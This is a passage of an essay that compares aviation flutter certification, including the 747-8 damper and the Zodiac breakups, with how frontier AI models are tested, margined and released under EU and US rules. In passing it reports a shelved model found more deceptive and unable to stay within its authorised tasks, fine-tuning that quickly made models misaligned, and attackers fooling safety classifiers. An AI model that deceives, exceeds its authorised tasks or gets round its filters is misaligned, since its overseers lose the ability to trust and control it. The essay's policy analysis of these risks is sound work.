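European rules measure some of these changes by the compute they use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI suggest that a company becomes responsible as a new provider if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute. This rule is useful because a company can check it before starting. But it resembles a flutter rule that exempted any change below a third of the aircraft's weight. In the experiments on abrupt changes described earlier, models became misaligned within a narrow window of fine-tuning, which takes a tiny fraction of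 the compute used to train them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to the FAA's approach for a developer's own updates. Companies that sign it promise to revise their safety report on a model when they have reason to think the report's argument no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools and more computing time per answer. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must revise the report before the release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

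California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Neither the Code nor the California law requires a developer to repeat every test. The developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter. An aircraft manufacturer also makes that decision at first, but then has to persuade the FAA.

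Some changes happen outside the developer's control. A customer can connect a model to a new database or give it a longer task without changing its parameters. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone can fine-tune them. An aircraft owner can also make unapproved changes, but inspectors can examine the aircraft and ground it.

### An aircraft that depends on its damper

During flight tests of the 747-8F freighter, Boeing found a vibration that started by itself and did not fully die out. It stopped growing at a certain size, like the vibration on the F-16 when it carries external loads. The FAA still considered it an instability, which the ordinary flutter rule forbids. Boeing proposed moving the outboard ailerons automatically to counter the vibration, which would reduce it but not eliminate it.

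The FAA allowed this under special conditions, which are rules for one design with features that the general rules do not anticipate. Boeing had to show that, with the new system switched off, the vibration stayed limited in size throughout the full flutter envelope, including the 15 percent margin (Federal Register, 2011). Boeing also had to allow for disturbances larger than the vibration.

With the system on, the aircraft had to be safe and controllable, and the remaining vibration had to cause no more than negligible wear and fatigue. The system had to work despite ice, variations in manufacturing, repairs and an engine carried as cargo under the wing. Flight trials had to confirm that damping was adequate up to the demonstrated dive speed.

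If the system failed in flight, the vibration was not allowed to break anything in the time the crew was likely to need, stop the pilots from reading their instruments, or feel enough like the shaking before a stall for them to confuse the two. If the pilots needed to act, they had to have a warning and a procedure. An airline was not allowed to send the aircraft out with the system already broken.

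A consulting firm, Leth and Associates, objected that Boeing was solving a safety problem by adding risk, and that other manufacturers might use the same remedy for worse design faults. It wanted passive methods used until the FAA had written general rules. The FAA agreed with many of these concerns but thought its conditions addressed them. It was not prepared to certify a system that suppressed divergent flutter, which grows until something breaks.

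For other automatic systems that affect the 747-8's structure, the FAA related the required flutter speed to how often the aircraft would fly with a fault:

Q = T·P

Q is P multiplied by T, where P is the probability of the failure per hour and T is the average number of hours the aircraft spends in the failed state. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft flies on for two hours each time, Q is 0.00002. A failure with a higher Q requires a clearance speed closer to the full margin for an undamaged aircraft. If the failure occurs more than once in 1,000 hours, the aircraft must keep the full margin.

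After this approval, a Department of Transportation directive required replacement electronic modules for the 747-8's flight controls, among other parts. An analysis had shown that divergent flutter could occur during a hard manoeuvre in a limited part of the flight envelope if certain systems had also failed.

Boeing later used a related device on the 787-10, and the FAA set separate terms for it in *Special Conditions* (2017). Eaglepubs' *Unsteady Aerodynamics, Aeroelasticity, & Flutter*, a textbook chapter, says the 787's system adds damping to a vibration that is already stable. It also says the FAA does not approve active flutter suppression, but that claim is too broad because there is a limited exception for the 747-8.

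### Releasing a model that depends on its filters

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 depended on classifiers that send dangerous requests to a weaker model. By the FAA's standard for the 747-8, the company would have had to show that Fable 5 was acceptably safe for public use without the classifiers. It probably could not have, since in April it had restricted a model of the same class because of its capabilities. A strict reading of the FAA's position would therefore have ruled out the release, however good the classifiers were.

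Applying the rule this strictly would also exclude many useful models, and the reason for it is weaker for models than for aircraft. If the classifiers fail, the developer can refuse all requests until they work again. A flight crew has to keep flying after a failure, which is why the FAA worries so much about that period.

The ban on flying with a broken system would therefore be one of the easier aviation rules for an AI developer to copy. Suppose a company receives a billion requests a day and its filter is down 0.1 percent of the time. If the model keeps answering, about a million requests a day go through unfiltered. The company can prevent this by having its software withhold every answer the filter has not checked, and customers would notice only a short interruption.

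This works when a filter has stopped running, but not when an attacker has fooled it, because the filter still appears to work. Anyone who downloads a model with published parameters can run it without its filters, so the FAA's test with the system switched off is the relevant one for such models.

### What a margin is measured in

Flutter rules set their margin in equivalent airspeed. The original 20 percent came from Army Air Corps research in the 1940s and was meant to allow for errors in stiffness. If every part of an aircraft loses the same proportion of its stiffness, the dynamic pressure at which the aircraft flutters falls by that proportion. Because dynamic pressure varies with the square of equivalent airspeed, a 20 percent margin in speed covers a general loss of about 31 percent of the stiffness, and today's 15 percent covers about 24 percent. The FAA's circular records the change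 but not how the agency arrived at the new figure.

In 1964 the agency explained why the margin had to be one of speed. Designers make an aircraft strong enough for violent manoeuvres, so it has strength to spare in ordinary flight. But flutter can start even in level flight, and the spare strength does not prevent it. The agency also rejected a complaint that it was pointless to require adequate damping without giving a number. It replied that no single minimum suited every aircraft, but that engineers still needed to measure damping to judge each case.

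Some AI developers have also set numerical safety buffers or testing intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, measured its buffer in effective compute, which is the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase. It aimed to set its warning level so that a model reaching it would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

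The companies chose these factors by their own judgement and had no record of earlier failures to check them against. Anthropic later dropped the factor of six, and the 2026 version of its policy relies on regular risk reports. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes its "High" and "Critical" levels in words and does not require a model to stay a fixed margin below them.

The EU's Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify a number or unit. The margin must suit the risk and allow for a model becoming more capable after its assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone might get around. The developer defines the levels of risk, chooses the margin and justifies both.

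| Margin | Unit | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flutter rule, 1945 | equivalent airspeed | 20% | military research |
| US flutter rule today | equivalent airspeed | 15% | revision by the FAA |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | effective compute | factor of 6 | company's judgement |
| EU Code, 2025 | none fixed | "appropriate" | developer's justification |

There is good reason for the Code not to set a single buffer. Gray Swan's stronger attacker multiplied the success rate by about 6 against Claude Fable 5.1 but by 65 against Sonnet 5, so a tenfold buffer would have been ample for Fable 5.1 and far too small for Sonnet 5. Flutter engineers can use one percentage for very different aircraft because the flutter equation relates speed to stiffness in all of them.

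A margin also depends on people staying within the limit. In 1998 a Mooney M20K broke up over California after its pilot flew well beyond the never-exceed speed of 196 knots. Investigators calculated that its elevators would flutter only above 241 knots, a margin of 23 percent. In its last seconds the aircraft reached a ground speed of 240 knots. Many people deliberately try to push AI models past their limits, which few pilots do with aircraft.

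### The Zodiac

A margin is worth little if nobody checks the calculation behind it. The FAA examines an airliner maker's evidence before approving the design.

In 2004 the FAA introduced a simpler system for light-sport aircraft, which had at most two seats and usually weighed no more than 1,320 pounds. The manufacturer declared that its design met standards written by industry groups at ASTM International, a standards body. The FAA issued a certificate for each aircraft after ground and flight tests but did not review the design. By January 2010 manufacturers had produced more than 100 designs under this system. It was an improvement because many of these aircraft replaced machines built to no standard.

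The Zodiac CH 601 XL qualified as a light sport airplane in 2005. Between February 2006 and March 2009, six broke up in flight in the United States and Europe, killing ten people. In April 2009 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot ground aircraft, asked the FAA to stop the type from flying. The board suspected flutter in all six breakups and considered the industry's standards deficient, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Asks FAA to Prohibit Further Flight of Light Sport Airplane*.

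The Zodiac's ailerons had no balance weights, so preventing flutter depended on tight control cables. In preliminary findings, the manufacturer said the aircraft was not prone to flutter. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA set up a special review team rather than grounding the type. On 6 November another Zodiac, an amateur-built one, lost both wings over Arkansas, killing its pilot (AviationPros, *Airplane Type NTSB Recommended to be Grounded Involved in Another Fatal Accident*). The next day the manufacturer issued a directive that effectively grounded the factory-built aircraft, and the FAA advised all owners to stop flying until they had made modifications. Five days later the FAA stopped issuing new certificates.

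The FAA's *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010) found that the manufacturer had designed the wing for loads 20 to 25 percent too low. The manufacturer's calculation assumed a 15-gallon fuel tank in each wing although 12 gallons was standard, which alone made the bending loads about 4 percent too low. The manufacturer also set too high a manoeuvring speed, the speed below which a pilot should be able to use full control without overloading the wing. It published 103 miles an hour instead of the correct 94, and at 103 a pilot could pull 4.8 times the force of gravity on a wing meant for 4.

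A competent outside reviewer could have found these errors on paper before anyone flew. The FAA concluded that flutter had contributed to the accidents but could not tell whether it broke the wings or began after they had started to bend. The manufacturer strengthened the wing and balanced the ailerons. Because these modifications changed the wing's stiffness, the FAA wanted a new ground vibration test, flutter calculation and flight test.

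Government approval would not necessarily have prevented the accidents, since the Electra was certified and still crashed. But the FAA cut the Electra's speed three days after the second crash, while most Zodiacs kept flying for more than three years after the first break-up. Much of the difference is probably because an airliner carries more people. The Zodiac's rules also left the manufacturer responsible for finding and correcting faults in its own design, and the manufacturer did not at first accept that the design had a fault.

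### Who can stop a frontier model

As of December 2026, no authority in the European Union or the United States routinely approves frontier models before release the way the FAA approves airliners. In both places, officials have more power to act against a model already on the market.

The EU's powers are clearer. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, order the developer to withdraw it, or fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice, much as aircraft manufacturers can follow an FAA circular. A developer that has signed the code sends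 the Commission's AI Office a report when it releases a model, or in some cases shortly afterwards, but does not have to wait for an answer.

The United States has no general federal licence for frontier models, but the government can still intervene. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Airliner manufacturers know beforehand what they have to show and who will judge it, whereas Anthropic learned three days after releasing the model that the release was unacceptable. California can fine a developer that breaks its reporting rules, but its law gives no official the job of approving a model.

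The decision to release therefore rests mainly with the developer. In September, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

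The delay is better evidence of restraint than a written promise, because it had a commercial cost. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, as the Zodiac's manufacturer had done. A company with lower standards could have released the same model without anyone's permission.

Outside testing could supply some of the missing checks. Signatories of the EU Code agree to use independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they cannot find a suitable one. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

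The 1964 flutter rule also contained a vague phrase, "reasonably probable", but a manufacturer that read it too generously could fail to get its aircraft approved. An AI company, by contrast, can still release its next model if it decides that outside testing is not "appropriate".
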